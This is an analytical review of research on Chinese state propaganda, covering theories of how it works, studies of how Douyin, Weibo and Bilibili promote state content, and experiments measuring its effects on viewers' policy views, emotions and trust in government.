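Many Chinese viewers dislike and mock *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state television evening news, yet the government broadcasts it nationwide at seven every night. Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, argues that such programmes can serve the state without convincing anyone. A government that can impose a dull programme on a whole country evidently has money and organisation, so a viewer may conclude that a protest against it would fail. The viewer also knows that everyone else has seen the same display. People come to think the state is stronger, but their opinion of it does not improve.

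Huang's argument is about hard propaganda, the heavy-handed slogans and official news that few people find persuasive. Soft propaganda, such as an engaging drama or a credible-looking news report, works by persuading people, if it works at all.

Promotion can signal the state's power only if users notice it and attribute it to the state. A Party slogan that tops every trending list for a week might signal power, but a boost of 0.08 hidden in a ranking score does not. Researchers can distinguish signalling from selection neglect by looking at what happens when people learn that the state arranged what they are seeing. Selection neglect should then weaken, while the signal should get stronger.

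### Acting on what other people believe

Little (2017), in *Propaganda and credulity*, shows how lies that most people see through can still change what most people do. In the model, the government inflates a public report of its own performance. A share *ε* of citizens believe the report, and the rest know that it is inflated. All citizens want their support to reflect the government's real performance, but also to match the support that others show. The weight they put on matching is *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1.

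The informed citizens act as if they believed this fraction of the exaggeration:

*λε* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *ε*))

Suppose a quarter of citizens are credulous, *λ* is 0.75, and the government adds ten points to its rating. The credulous behave as if all ten points were real, and the informed behave as if 43% of them were. Average behaviour shifts by 5.7 points, but average belief shifts by only 2.5. As *λ* approaches 1, the informed come close to copying the credulous completely. The credulous don't copy the informed in return, because they don't know the rating is inflated.

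Little also finds that the government tends to use a lot of propaganda when citizens respond to it least. If real governments behave that way, heavy promotion is not evidence that promotion works.

The model depends on a report that everyone sees. A trending list comes close to that, but people cannot know what appears in a stranger's personalised feed. The theory therefore predicts that promoting a topic on a public list will produce more conformity than promoting it in personalised feeds. It also predicts much more conformity when people sign a petition or speak at work than when they vote in a secret ballot.

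In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann describes a related process that does not require citizens to be credulous. She argues that most people fear isolation more than being wrong, so they watch which opinions are gaining support, speak up if their own is gaining and fall silent if it is losing. Their silence makes the losing side look even weaker, and more of its supporters go quiet. The process depends on second-order beliefs, and Noelle-Neumann writes that people rely on the mass media for their picture of what others think about most subjects beyond their own circle.

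Her institute measured willingness to speak by asking West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers brought up a controversial subject. In August 1972 it compared two groups who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, those who welcomed the prospect and those who feared it. Of those who welcomed it, 53% said they would join the conversation, compared with 28% of those who feared it, although the fearful group was much larger. The gap appeared among people with and without an interest in politics. However, the conversation was imaginary, and people who welcome a change may enjoy talking about it for other reasons.

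Noelle-Neumann also found exceptions. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw were a clear minority but were at least as willing to speak up as the majority. She suggested that a long struggle can reduce the losing side to a hard core of people who no longer care about being isolated.

Later research supports a modest version of the theory. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) pools 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and reports a correlation of 0.10 between the support people think their opinion has and their willingness to express it. Perceived support therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness to speak out. The correlation was no weaker online. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them personally.

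A small effect might still accumulate as one person's silence encourages others to stay silent. *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence* tracks opinions on unemployment through three rounds of a survey and finds that people's willingness to speak changes over time along with the climate of opinion they perceive. In China, dissenters may fear the police as well as their neighbours, so the pooled figure could understate the effect there.

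It is less clear whether people who stay silent eventually change their minds. Noelle-Neumann expected people to notice a shift in the opinions around them before changing their own, and during the 1972 election campaign she found that voting intentions moved toward the side that displayed its views more forcefully. On this account, promoting a topic first changes what people think the majority believes, then what they are willing to say, and finally, if at all, their private opinions. Publishing a trustworthy anonymous poll should stop this process, but it would have little effect on people the videos had persuaded directly.

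### What people think about

A government may gain just from shifting people's attention to different issues. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on. They also measured how much space and prominence the local and national news gave each issue. The voters' priorities and the news emphasis correlated at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. The priorities of voters who leaned toward one candidate mostly matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side, so these voters weren't just paying attention to the coverage they preferred.

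McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is often unsuccessful at telling people what to think but "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". They warned that their correlation did not prove his claim, because editors may have been following their readers.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports an experiment in which news outlets ran stories on chosen policy areas. Over a week, the stories produced 13,166 additional Twitter posts on those subjects, or about 63% of a normal day's volume. This establishes an effect on what people discuss in public, but not on their opinions.

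When a platform promotes a video of soldiers rescuing flood victims, the video displaces something else, perhaps a post about why the dam failed. Even a viewer who doesn't believe the video spends that time on the rescue instead. If this has an agenda-setting effect, people will name different problems as the most important, but their answers to direct questions about the dam won't change. Their overall rating of the government could still rise if they base it on whatever comes to mind first.

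### Backlash, and the pull toward softer content

Huang also argues that hard propaganda can backfire. A preposterous message reminds people of what they dislike about the regime and they argue against it in their heads, so their opinion of the regime should end up lower than if the platform had promoted nothing. Backlash and signalling can both affect the same person. In an experiment Huang ran in China in 2016, crude messages lowered opinions of the state but also reduced willingness to protest. Huang sees this as a trade-off that helps the state in the short run but becomes dangerous if its control later weakens.

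Ranking may lead governments to promote softer material, whether or not they plan to. When a platform adds the same boost to every approved video, those with the highest predicted engagement still rank above the others, and they are unlikely to be readings of Party documents. When an official chooses the top entry of a trending list by hand, predicted engagement doesn't determine the choice. Persuasion is therefore a more plausible mechanism for the main feed, and signalling is more plausible for the trending list.

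Softer content may also change people's values, which Bayes' rule does not cover. New evidence can change how probable a viewer thinks it is that a flood-control policy works, but a preference for national unity over a free press is not a factual claim that a report can make more or less probable. Horz (2023), in *Identity Propaganda*, models propaganda that changes which group people identify with in order to change how they behave, and notes that earlier studies generally found it effective at mobilising people. Viewers affected in this way might describe themselves differently and turn out for the group, yet answer factual questions as before. A survey limited to facts about government performance would therefore miss this change, although it is the closest of the effects discussed here to what "mainstream values" suggests.

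### What each theory predicts

The entries on persistence are partly inferences from the mechanisms, because several of the original papers consider a single decision or a single moment.

| Theory | Private belief | Outward compliance | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational discounting | Little change, none if the outlet always praises | Follows belief | Little to persist |
| Exit | Small change, least among sceptics | Small change | Shrinks as users leave |
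| Selection neglect | Large change in some people, none in others | Follows belief | Until people notice what is missing |
| Repetition and familiarity | Grows with exposure | Follows belief | Longer than after one message |
| Signal of power | The state seems stronger, not better | Rises | While the state looks strong |
| Matching the credulous | Changes only among the credulous | Rises widely where conformity matters | While others seem to believe |
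| Spiral of silence | Perceived majority shifts first, own opinion perhaps later | Rises | Builds over time, but a trusted poll could break it |
| Agenda setting | Priorities change, positions do not | Little change | Until the topics change |
| Backlash | Turns against the state | May still rise through fear | Legitimacy erodes over the long term |

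## What Chinese platforms promote

Unlike X, Chinese platforms do not publish their ranking code. To study whether they promote state-approved content, researchers therefore record what the apps display and look for patterns that popularity alone would not produce. They have done this for Douyin, Weibo and the video site Bilibili.

### Douyin's trending page

In the spring of 2020, regime-affiliated accounts supplied more of Douyin's trending videos than any other group. These are accounts run by the Party, a government body or a state media outlet. Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, recorded the 50 topics on the trending page every hour from 18 March to 17 June. That December they collected the 50,813 videos listed under those topics. They left topics about Covid-19 out of the main analysis because the pandemic had increased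 official output. Of the remaining videos, 42.5% came from regime-affiliated accounts, 30.8% from ordinary users, 14.7% from celebrities and 12.0% from other media.

Most of the official videos had nothing to do with politics. Lu and Pan defined propaganda broadly, as anything about the regime, even a notice of road closures in Beijing, plus anything that denigrated foreign countries or dissidents. Only 33.7% of the videos from regime-affiliated accounts met that definition. Human-interest stories, such as one about the year's largest supermoon, made up 30.0%, breaking news 14.0%, entertainment 10.4% and business news 3.8%. The remaining 8.1% were positive energy stories, such as one about a delivery rider who rescued six people who had fainted, which Lu and Pan counted separately if no official appeared in them.

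Multiplying these shares shows that about 14% of all trending videos were propaganda from regime-affiliated accounts. Adding those accounts' positive-energy stories brings the figure to about 18%. The 42.5% is therefore a much better measure of who made the videos than of what they were about.

Lu and Pan suggest that a supermoon video may win an audience for later propaganda, or draw attention away from subjects the government does not want people to discuss. Their earlier work, *Capturing Clicks*, describes how the Chinese government uses clickbait headlines to get more views. The Douyin videos also had features that tend to attract attention. They were brighter than any other group's and about as short as ordinary users' videos.

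Deliberate promotion may not explain the regime-affiliated accounts on Douyin's trending page. Party committees own or supervise most of China's newspapers and broadcasters, so these accounts would fill a trending page full of news even if Douyin ranked purely by popularity. The breakdown by account type supports this explanation.

| Type of account | Accounts with trending videos | Videos per account | Propaganda, all topics | Propaganda, topics with no other accounts |
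|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and Party bodies | 665 | 2.8 | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Party daily newspapers | 160 | 8.9 | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Other state newspapers | 216 | 12.1 | 29.5% | 36.8% |
| Other state media, such as local TV | 1,005 | 8.4 | 31.2% | 37.4% |

Multiplying the first two columns shows that media outlets posted about 87% of these videos, and government and Party bodies only 13%.

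The last column comes from Lu and Pan's attempt to identify topics that officials had placed on the page. They worried that propaganda might be scarce there only because users ignored it, in which case the 33.7% would reflect audience demand rather than the government's priorities. Douyin did not choose every topic by popularity. In 2018, for instance, it worked with the Ministry of Public Security to promote a topic saluting the police and army. To find similar cases, Lu and Pan checked who had posted under each topic. Many topics had videos only from regime-affiliated accounts, and many others had none from them. If the public had made a topic popular, some ordinary users would probably have posted about it, so Lu and Pan treated topics with only regime-affiliated accounts as likely official placements. Propaganda was more common in those topics, but it still made up less than half of the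 videos from each type of account.

The inference is plausible for a topic like "Gong Zheng appointed acting mayor of Shanghai", which seems unlikely to have become popular by itself. But private outlets in China are not allowed to report political news freely, and few people would film a video about an appointment, so other accounts may be absent only because they were unable to cover the story. Another topic in the group was a rise in the price of helmets for electric bikes, which riders may well have looked up without prompting. If videos from other accounts were deleted before December, a mixed topic could also have looked purely official. But Lu and Pan also collected some videos in real time, and found no substantive differences in content between the two sets.

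Douyin opens on a feed of recommended videos, and users have to tap the search button to reach the trending page. Lu and Pan counted the videos listed on that page but did not measure how many people watched them, and their data do not cover the main feed.

### Five million official videos

For the year from June 2020, Lu and colleagues collected all the videos they could find from regime-affiliated accounts on Douyin, trending or not. Their final dataset has 5,141,521 videos from 18,684 accounts. Police and other security bodies ran 6,099 of the accounts, more than state media (4,510) or propaganda departments (2,144). The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers could not identify private contractors who post for the government without saying so.

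Coders watched a sample of 18,571 videos, and the researchers put the share of propaganda at nearly 49%. They used a different definition from Lu and Pan, so the figure does not show that propaganda had increased since that earlier study. The new definition covered content intended to win favour for the regime. It included "moral society" videos but left out government announcements, roughly the reverse of the earlier study. Moral society videos portray the Chinese people and their government as good, and largely overlap with positive energy. The coders agreed 74% of the time, so the 49% is approximate.

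Much of the rest was entertainment, and officials have reasons to post it that have little to do with values. Views and likes are public, so superiors can easily compare accounts and reward the popular ones. A county fire brigade, for example, may post a video of a dancing pensioner just to meet a target.

Lu and colleagues also compared official and unofficial videos that trended between 1 and 17 June 2020. Entertainment or sensational stories made up 86.2% of the unofficial videos, nationalism 2.4% and the Party line less than 1%. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a Stanford summary of the research, reports that videos from regime-affiliated accounts were 25% entertainment, 21% moral society, 11% nationalism and 8% Party line.

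Moral-society videos were not prominent among the unofficial trending videos. If Douyin was promoting values regardless of who expressed them, more uplifting clips by ordinary users should have reached the page. Any favouritism may have been toward official accounts rather than uplifting content in general. But ordinary users may have made few such videos, or Douyin may have sent them to its separate Positive Energy section. The 17-day period was also short.

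#### Who copies whom

To see how videos moved between levels of government, Lu and colleagues used software that compares two videos frame by frame and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.75 or more as a match. On average, only about 10% of local accounts' videos matched one from a central account. The rate peaked on 22 May 2021, the day the rice scientist Yuan Longping died, but was still below half.

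Central accounts also reposted local material. One video, about a nine-year-old girl in Jiangxi province who carried a lost three-year-old to the police, used security-camera footage, photographs of the girl with officers, and poignant music. On the sampled days, 59,514 of the central accounts' videos (31%) matched a video from a local account. The local account had posted first in 32,930 of these cases (55%).

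Lu and colleagues call this flow from local to central accounts the predominant pattern. It predominates among the matched videos, but those 32,930 are only 17% of the central videos in the sample. Posting first also doesn't prove that an account was the source. The dataset has about 33 local accounts for every central one, so if local and central accounts all took a clip from the same bystander, a local account would usually post it first. On the other hand, Lu and colleagues think they have undercounted local origins, because when a central account copies a city's video and a county then copies it as well, the comparison with the county wrongly treats the central account as the source.

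Central accounts received more likes, comments and reshares for videos that had first appeared locally than for their other videos, even though the local material contained more propaganda, especially about moral society. SCCEI's conclusion that local government videos get more engagement than centrally produced ones is broader than this result, because central accounts posted both groups of videos.

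The difference may arise because local officials make more appealing videos, or because editors at central accounts choose local clips that have already done well. Promotion could also produce it. If Douyin showed uplifting videos to more people, the videos would get more likes even if each viewer was no more likely to like them. The study compared total engagement, not engagement per view, so it cannot separate a video's appeal from the number of times Douyin showed it.

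### Weibo's Hot Search List

Some promotion on Weibo is visible to anyone. When the Hot Search List returned from its suspension in early 2018, a state-media article titled "Rural Revitalization in the New Era" appeared above the first-ranked topic, according to South China Morning Post's *Microblogging site Weibo reveals big changes after government rebuke*. Later versions of the list had a position for positive energy above the numbered ranks. Any interference with the ranks themselves, which Weibo presents as a measure of popularity, would be much harder to detect.

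Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, recorded the list every five minutes from 22 May to 29 September 2020, except for a week in June when the regulator suspended it again. Weibo later published the list's formula, which adds up a topic's searches, discussion and reads, then multiplies the total by the rate at which users interact with the topic's results page. A list that followed this formula should change smoothly as people's interest rises and falls.

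Almost no new topics joined Weibo's list between midnight and seven in the morning, and the flow stopped and restarted far more abruptly than users' own activity did. Cui and Kertész conclude that people at Weibo control the list, but the timing does not show which topics those people prefer.

Stronger evidence came from counting how many different topics had occupied each rank. Popular topics tend to hold the top places for a long time, so the count should be low there and rise steadily further down. On Weibo's list, the count dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33, which meant topics stayed there unusually long.

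Cui and Kertész reproduced this pattern with a simple model of 500 topics. At each step, one randomly chosen topic gains a point and the list is sorted again, which gives a smooth curve. They then "anchored" one rank by requiring an extra margin, *δ*, to move past it. Suppose *δ* is 5 and the topic at rank 33 has 100 points. A topic below it needs more than 105 points to take its place, instead of just over 100. Fewer topics pass through that rank, so the curve dips there, as it does in the real data.

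They also looked at the topics that had stayed at an anchored rank for more than two hours. International news, mostly about politics, made up a larger share of topics at ranks 8, 28 and 33, but not 16, than at six ordinary ranks. Most topics leave the list from near the bottom, but an unusual number disappeared straight from rank 33. Most of these were about international politics, including Britain's suspension of its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and American sanctions on 24 Chinese companies over construction in the South China Sea.

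People outside the company also try to manipulate the list, and in January 2018 Weibo told China Daily that its ranking system could not eliminate this. But anyone inflating searches with fake accounts would struggle to hold a topic at exactly rank 33, because its rank also depends on every other topic. Political topics may simply last longer than others. *Unveiling the making of trending topics on a digital platform* reports that they lasted longer than topics about social events, everyday life and entertainment. That could explain why they stayed on the list, but not why they stuck at particular ranks. Intervention by Weibo is the most likely explanation.

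Weibo's aim is less clear. Cui and Kertész mention the government's campaign for positive content and commercial interests as possible motives, but their method cannot distinguish between them. It also cannot establish that Weibo was promoting the anchored topics. In the model, the extra margin makes it harder for a topic to be overtaken, but also harder for it to move up. An editor could have fixed the news about the extradition treaty at rank 33 either to keep it visible or to keep it out of the top ten.

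*The Fabricated Hotspots*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, makes a stronger claim based on 939,100 entries on Weibo's list. It describes a strategy in which military events disappear from the list while distracting stories are amplified. To establish this, researchers would need to know what people were searching for at the time, as well as what made the list. A military story might be missing because Weibo removed it, because censors had already deleted the posts about it, or because few people were interested. A celebrity divorce on the same day might have made the list without being amplified.

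### Bilibili's recommendations

The Bilibili study, *Recommending the State* (Lu, Liu and Zhou, 2026), comes closest to testing a recommendation system itself. It examined what the site suggests to people who are already watching a state account's video. The researchers recorded the 100 trending videos every hour for 91 days, along with the top ten recommendations for each. More than 80% of the recommendations that accompanied a trending state video were also from state accounts, according to an account of their conference talk, *Impacts of Social Media Algorithms on The Amplification of Chinese State Propaganda* (Bruns, 2026). The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Communication*.

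The researchers also matched 195 state accounts with 193 non-state accounts and collected the videos on their home pages. State videos again led to other state videos much more often than non-state videos did. The rate was highest for politics but still high for entertainment.

A system that only matched topics could produce some of this without favouring the state. Suppose 90% of recommendations are on the same topic as the current video, and the system ignores who made them. If state accounts make 85% of the site's political news, then at least 76% of the recommendations after a political news video will be from state accounts (0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765). These numbers are invented, but state accounts likely do make a large share of political news, because private news reporting is restricted.

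Entertainment is a better test, because state accounts presumably produce only a small share of entertainment videos. If that share is 5%, the same system would recommend state videos after an entertainment video at most 13% of the time, even if every off-topic recommendation were political news. Topic alone therefore can't easily explain the high rate that Lu, Liu and Zhou found for state entertainment.

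The pattern could still come from shared audiences or uploaders. If people who watch one video from the state broadcaster often watch another, a system that predicts engagement will learn to recommend the second. It may also suggest more videos by the same uploader. Neither effect requires a mandate, and matching accounts by type removes neither. A stricter test would exclude recommendations from the same uploader, then compare state and non-state videos with the same topic and similar audiences. If state videos still appeared more often than their predicted engagement would explain, promotion would be the better explanation.

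How often the system recommends state videos to people watching something else also matters. Suppose a viewer keeps choosing recommendations at random and the chance of going from one state video to another is always 80%. They will watch state videos in runs of five on average. If the chance of moving from a non-state video to a state one is *q*, state videos will make up *q* / (*q* + 0.2) of what they watch in the long run. That is 9% if *q* is 0.02, but 50% if *q* is 0.2. The 80% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much state content people see overall.

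Lu, Liu and Zhou simulated such chains of recommendations. Chains that began with state news or politics were still dominated by those videos after many steps, while chains that began with state entertainment moved away from it sooner. Chains that began with non-state videos became varied more quickly. Bruns reports the suggestion that this pattern balances political and commercial interests, since Bilibili can keep recommending state news to its viewers without pushing it as hard on people who came for entertainment. If so, the system gives more state content mainly to people who have already chosen some, and does much less to reach sceptics.

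Bilibili also promotes videos by hand, including non-political ones. *BiliPicks* (Liu, 2026) compiles seven years of the site's Weekly Picks, a series of themed video recommendations. The average issue grew from 13.0 videos in the first half-year to 46.8 in the last. Mobile games, humanities and history, and popular science gained the most share, while single-player games lost the most. The analysis doesn't separate state accounts from others, so it cannot show whether the series favours them. But a company that routinely promotes games and science may have ordinary commercial reasons for placements that look odd to outsiders.

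### From the screen to the viewer

None of these studies compares a platform before and after a mandate. The 2020 rules took effect in March, the same month Lu and Pan began recording Douyin's trending page, and Cui and Kertész started two months later. Weibo had been placing state articles above its list since 2018. So even where a platform probably intervened, the data do not show that the written rules were the reason.

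The Douyin and Weibo results also predate the 2022 provisions and the later campaign against information bubbles. They are evidence of what the two companies did in 2020 and 2021, but only a rough guide to what the companies do now.

The evidence is strongest on exposure, since all three platforms displayed state material prominently. On Weibo, the evidence also points to intervention in the ranking. Evidence of attention is mostly limited to likes, comments and reshares, and these studies did not measure belief.

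## Experiments that show approved content to people in China

Researchers test how viewers respond to approved content by recruiting people in China online, showing real propaganda to a random selection of them, and comparing their survey answers with those of people who saw something neutral or nothing. These experiments have no feed or ranking system, so a positive result indicates what effect promoted content could have once a user is watching it.

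In the experiments below, approved content often shifts people's views on a single policy and can make them angry at foreigners, but it rarely improves their opinion of the government. Its effect on their willingness to object varies with the message.

### A draft law and a one-minute video

In August 2023 China's parliament proposed to punish clothing and speech "detrimental to the spirit of the Chinese people" with five to ten days' detention and fines of up to 5,000 yuan. Lawyers warned that the wording was so vague that police could apply it to almost anything. About 100,000 people commented through parliament's website during the month-long consultation, compared with a median of 322 for draft laws. Meanwhile, videos defending the proposal spread on Douyin. They count as approved content because they promoted a law the government wanted, but nobody has shown that officials commissioned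 them or that Douyin boosted them.

In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) ran an experiment while the consultation was still open. They assigned 2,122 participants to watch a one-minute nationalist clip supporting the law, a critical clip, one of each, or no video. The clips came from Douyin, and the nationalist ones had more than 300,000 likes each. Participants could then write a comment, which the researchers promised to pass to the government anonymously. Unlike a survey answer, a comment might conceivably affect the law.

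Among people who saw no video, 11.4% wrote a comment opposing the law and 5.6% wrote one supporting it. The nationalist clips cut opposing comments by 4.8 percentage points and raised supportive ones by 4.0. The critical clips raised opposing comments by 6.6 points and left supportive ones unchanged. These figures are averages across an emotional and a calm version of each clip, and the effects of the two versions differed greatly.

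| What participants watched | Opposing comments | Supportive comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist, emotional | −7.1 points | +8.1 points |
| Nationalist, calm | (−2.3) | (−0.5) |
| Critical, emotional | (+2.0) | (−0.6) |
| Critical, calm | +11.4 | (−0.2) |
| Both emotional clips | (+0.3) | (+0.2) |

The figures in parentheses could be due to chance. Each version was a single clip, so the differences may come from the particular speaker or script rather than from emotion.

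People who saw both emotional clips commented much like people who saw none. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the two messages cancelled each other out. Surprisingly, though, the critical clip raised opposing comments by 7.4 points when added to the nationalist clip but by only 2.0 points on its own. Part of that difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a nationalist video has the most effect on people who don't see a critical response, and ranking systems strongly influence whether they see one. Fisman and colleagues also searched Douyin and Kuaishou for videos about the law and examined the 50 most relevant. They estimated views from likes and found that nationalist videos had nearly 90% of them.

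The 11.4% does not show how many ordinary users would object to a law, because every participant first read material that encourages people to comment. It described a migrant worker who died during a police intervention, the number of comments people had already sent, and an earlier draft that public comments had changed. Right after the video, before participants read these texts, the researchers also asked whether they had an opinion to offer on the new rule, using Chinese wording that leans toward criticism. The critical clips clearly raised willingness to offer one and the emotional nationalist clip lowered it, but the two nationalist clips together had no clear effect. The evidence that nationalist clips suppress criticism therefore comes mostly from one emotional video.

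#### Minds changed, or critics silenced

People who write nothing after watching a nationalist clip may have come to like the law, or may have concluded that others despise its critics. Fisman and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how unpatriotic they considered people who proposed changes to the law, and how unpatriotic they thought others would consider those people. The emotional nationalist clip raised participants' own ratings by 0.84 points and their guesses about others' ratings by 1.18. It therefore changed both personal attitudes and beliefs about what others think, as the spiral of silence would require.

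To separate the two, the researchers recruited 536 more people later that September. Each watched a nationalist clip, either emotional or calm, and then read that earlier participants had given critics an average rating of 5.14, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. In the main experiment, the emotional clip had produced 8.7 points more supportive comments than the calm one. Among people who read the average rating, the difference was −0.4 points, and the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

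The abstract's conclusion that this information "completely erased any effect of the video" is too strong. For opposing comments, the difference between the emotional and calm clips went from −4.6 points to −1.2, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the information may have made no difference. This is a problem for the theory, which is mainly about critics who keep quiet, because the clear result concerns supporters. The informed participants did write more opposing comments overall, as the theory predicts. But everyone in the follow-up received the information, so they can only be compared with people who answered earlier in the month, when the public debate may have been different.

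Participants may also have feared the government more than their neighbours. Fisman and colleagues tested this with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without identifying them. Two groups counted how many statements on a list worried them, without saying which. One group's list included an extra statement, that the government would punish citizens who voiced opposing opinions. That group's average count was a little over 0.1 higher, which suggests that roughly one person in ten worried about punishment. The researchers could rule out a share above two in ten, and they concluded that fear was not a major factor. But one in ten is not negligible compared with the emotional clip's total effect on opposing comments, which was seven points. All 312 people tested had also watched the emotional nationalist clip, so the result cannot show whether it made them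 more afraid.

#### Six months later

Fisman and colleagues contacted the participants again after six and twelve months and received 333 replies, a response rate of 16%. Fewer than one in ten respondents clearly remembered the content of the proposed rule, and the effect of the clips on their stated willingness to comment had disappeared.

These replies are weak evidence that a one-minute video leaves no trace after half a year, though that is plausible. Of those who had seen a nationalist clip, 16.1% said they would be willing to comment again, compared with 17.7% of those who had seen no video. The published percentages imply groups of about 87 and 68 people. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −13 to +10 points, which easily includes an effect as large as the original. The people who replied may also have been unusual.

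A short-lived effect can still be useful to a government. The consultation lasted 30 days, and its record does not include criticism that people withheld during that time.

### Views on particular policies

State television has argued for opposite policies in different years. In July 2016 it dismissed an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea as invalid, and a year later it promoted dialogue with the Philippines. In *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu used such reversals to make realistic news segments for opposing sides. Their 830 participants each watched one segment on the Philippines and one on state-owned companies. Each segment favoured one of two official positions or stayed neutral.

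Viewers moved toward the position they had seen. Compared with the neutral segment, the pro-market segment raised support for market reform by 0.32 standard deviations, and the segment favouring state control lowered it by 0.20. The conciliatory segment on the Philippines moved foreign-policy views toward cooperation by 0.18 standard deviations, and the tougher one moved them away from it by 0.26. The effects did not depend on participants' prior views on markets or sovereignty.

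When the researchers asked directly about state-owned companies, both one-sided segments on the Philippines had lowered support for market reform by nearly half as much as the segment that argued for state control. A territorial dispute has no obvious bearing on how to run a company. This result calls for some caution, because it may be chance, or people may have been responding to something besides the arguments.

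*The Effects of Television News Propaganda* (Pan, Shao and Xu, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the videos appeared to work through persuasion. Participants could also have taken a segment as a sign of what the government currently wanted and answered accordingly. Most could have done so, since 86% identified the videos as coming from the state broadcaster, CCTV.

Two days later, 354 of the participants answered the questions again. On the researchers' combined measures of policy views, only the segment in favor of state control still had a clear effect, of 0.46 s.d., although the abstract says that the effects persisted for up to 48 hours. Among the same people, the effect of the pro-market segment had dropped from 0.32 to 0.02 s.d. The effects of the two foreign-policy segments were no longer distinguishable from zero.

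#### The COVID reversal

China abruptly abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, which gave researchers a chance to test propaganda during a real policy change. That month, Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, showed 3,314 people excerpts from Xinhua, the state news agency. Some read a soft message in which health experts explained why reopening was now safe. Others read a hard message, full of slogans, that ordered the country to adjust. A comparison group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

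On a seven-point scale, the soft message raised support for reopening by 0.25 points and the hard one by 0.17. The difference could be due to chance, so the expert evidence may have added nothing to the bare announcement that the official line had changed. Yang and Zhu suggest that some participants had already wanted reopening and now felt comfortable saying so. If they are right, the propaganda reversed preference falsification by leading people to reveal opinions they had hidden because of an earlier official line.

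#### Two reports on one experiment

Propaganda for foreign aid has to overcome the objection that the money could be spent at home. In early 2026, Shuyuan Shen and Shuyan Huang tested messages adapted from *People's Daily*. Different messages described aid as earning China money, demonstrating its leadership, helping it compete with the West, winning it gratitude abroad or relieving suffering. *Framing Foreign Aid* (Shen and Huang, 2026), published in April, reported no average effect among 2,959 participants. A revised version published in June, *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid* (Shen and Huang, 2026), included 2,954 participants and reported that the strongest messages raised support for aid by about 0.1 standard deviations.

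Shen and Huang analyzed the same answers in April and June but grouped the participants differently. In April, they split the readers of each message into those who saw a *People's Daily* label and those who did not, and compared them with people who had read no message. In June, they combined the labelled and unlabelled readers, which doubled the size of each message group. They also added people who had read only a statistic about the size of China's aid to the comparison group, which at least doubled it, and adjusted for characteristics such as earlier support for aid. The larger groups made the estimates more precise.

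The two papers' estimates were similar. An appendix to the April paper put the effect of the message on competition with the West at 0.11 after adjustment, with a standard error of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both papers are therefore compatible with a small positive effect, and April's "no effect" is better read as "too small for this comparison to detect". The June analysis makes fuller use of the data, but it appeared after the first result was public, so its significant result deserves less weight than if the analysis had been fixed in advance. Shen and Huang report that the estimates remain similar, though less certain, without the adjustments or with the original comparison group.

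The message about economic returns raised general support for aid, but not when the question reminded participants of needs at home.

### Anger at foreigners

The longest-lasting effects in these experiments were on emotions and attitudes to other countries. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed clips from television dramas, state newscasts and state-backed social media accounts to more than 6,800 people in China. The clips focused on foreign violations of Chinese sovereignty, and each had already drawn hundreds of thousands or millions of views. Watching them made participants angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still measurable five to seven days later. Participants who had seen a clip were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War.

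The petition is useful evidence because it records something people did, though signing was safe, since it put them on the government's side. Mattingly and Yao found that the clips directed viewers' anger abroad but had no effect on how they rated the government's performance or on how willing they said they were to protest against the state.

Zhang and Liu judged soft propaganda much less favourably. They analysed seven million posts by 96 state media accounts from 2009 to 2023 and ran two large randomized experiments. They report that mixing political messages with entertainment had become far more common but did not increase engagement, political knowledge or emotional attachment to the government. It also alienated people who came for serious content.

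These two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. "Soft propaganda" covers both a war drama that leaves viewers furious with Japan and a policy announcement with jokes added, and there is no reason to expect people to respond to both in the same way. Fury with Japan is also different from attachment to Beijing, and neither team found that soft content improved people's view of their own government.

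If the most engaging approved videos are emotional nationalist clips, boosting all approved videos equally will favour those clips, and a mandate to spread mainstream values may mostly spread resentment of foreigners. The videos about the 2023 draft law fit this pattern, since emotional clips received about four-fifths of all views of nationalist videos. But those figures cover only one controversy and do not show whether users looked for the clips or the platforms promoted them.

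### Opinion of the government

Even propaganda that changes people's views on policy usually does not change their opinion of the government. The news segments that Pan and colleagues made did not detectably change trust in the central government, which averaged 8.1 out of 10, or in local government, which averaged 6.7. Their sample was too small to rule out changes of up to about half a point. The segments also had no detectable effect on nationalism or willingness to complain to officials.

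In the COVID experiment, Yang and Zhu asked participants to rate how successful the past three years of policy had been. None of the messages raised the rating, although the comparison group's average of 5.13 out of 7 left room for an increase. One group, which read November's expert case for zero-COVID and then December's expert case for reopening, gave a rating 0.16 points lower than the comparison group's, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. This is probably because each article undermined the other. The finding needs to be replicated, since it was one of many comparisons and the result was not overwhelming.

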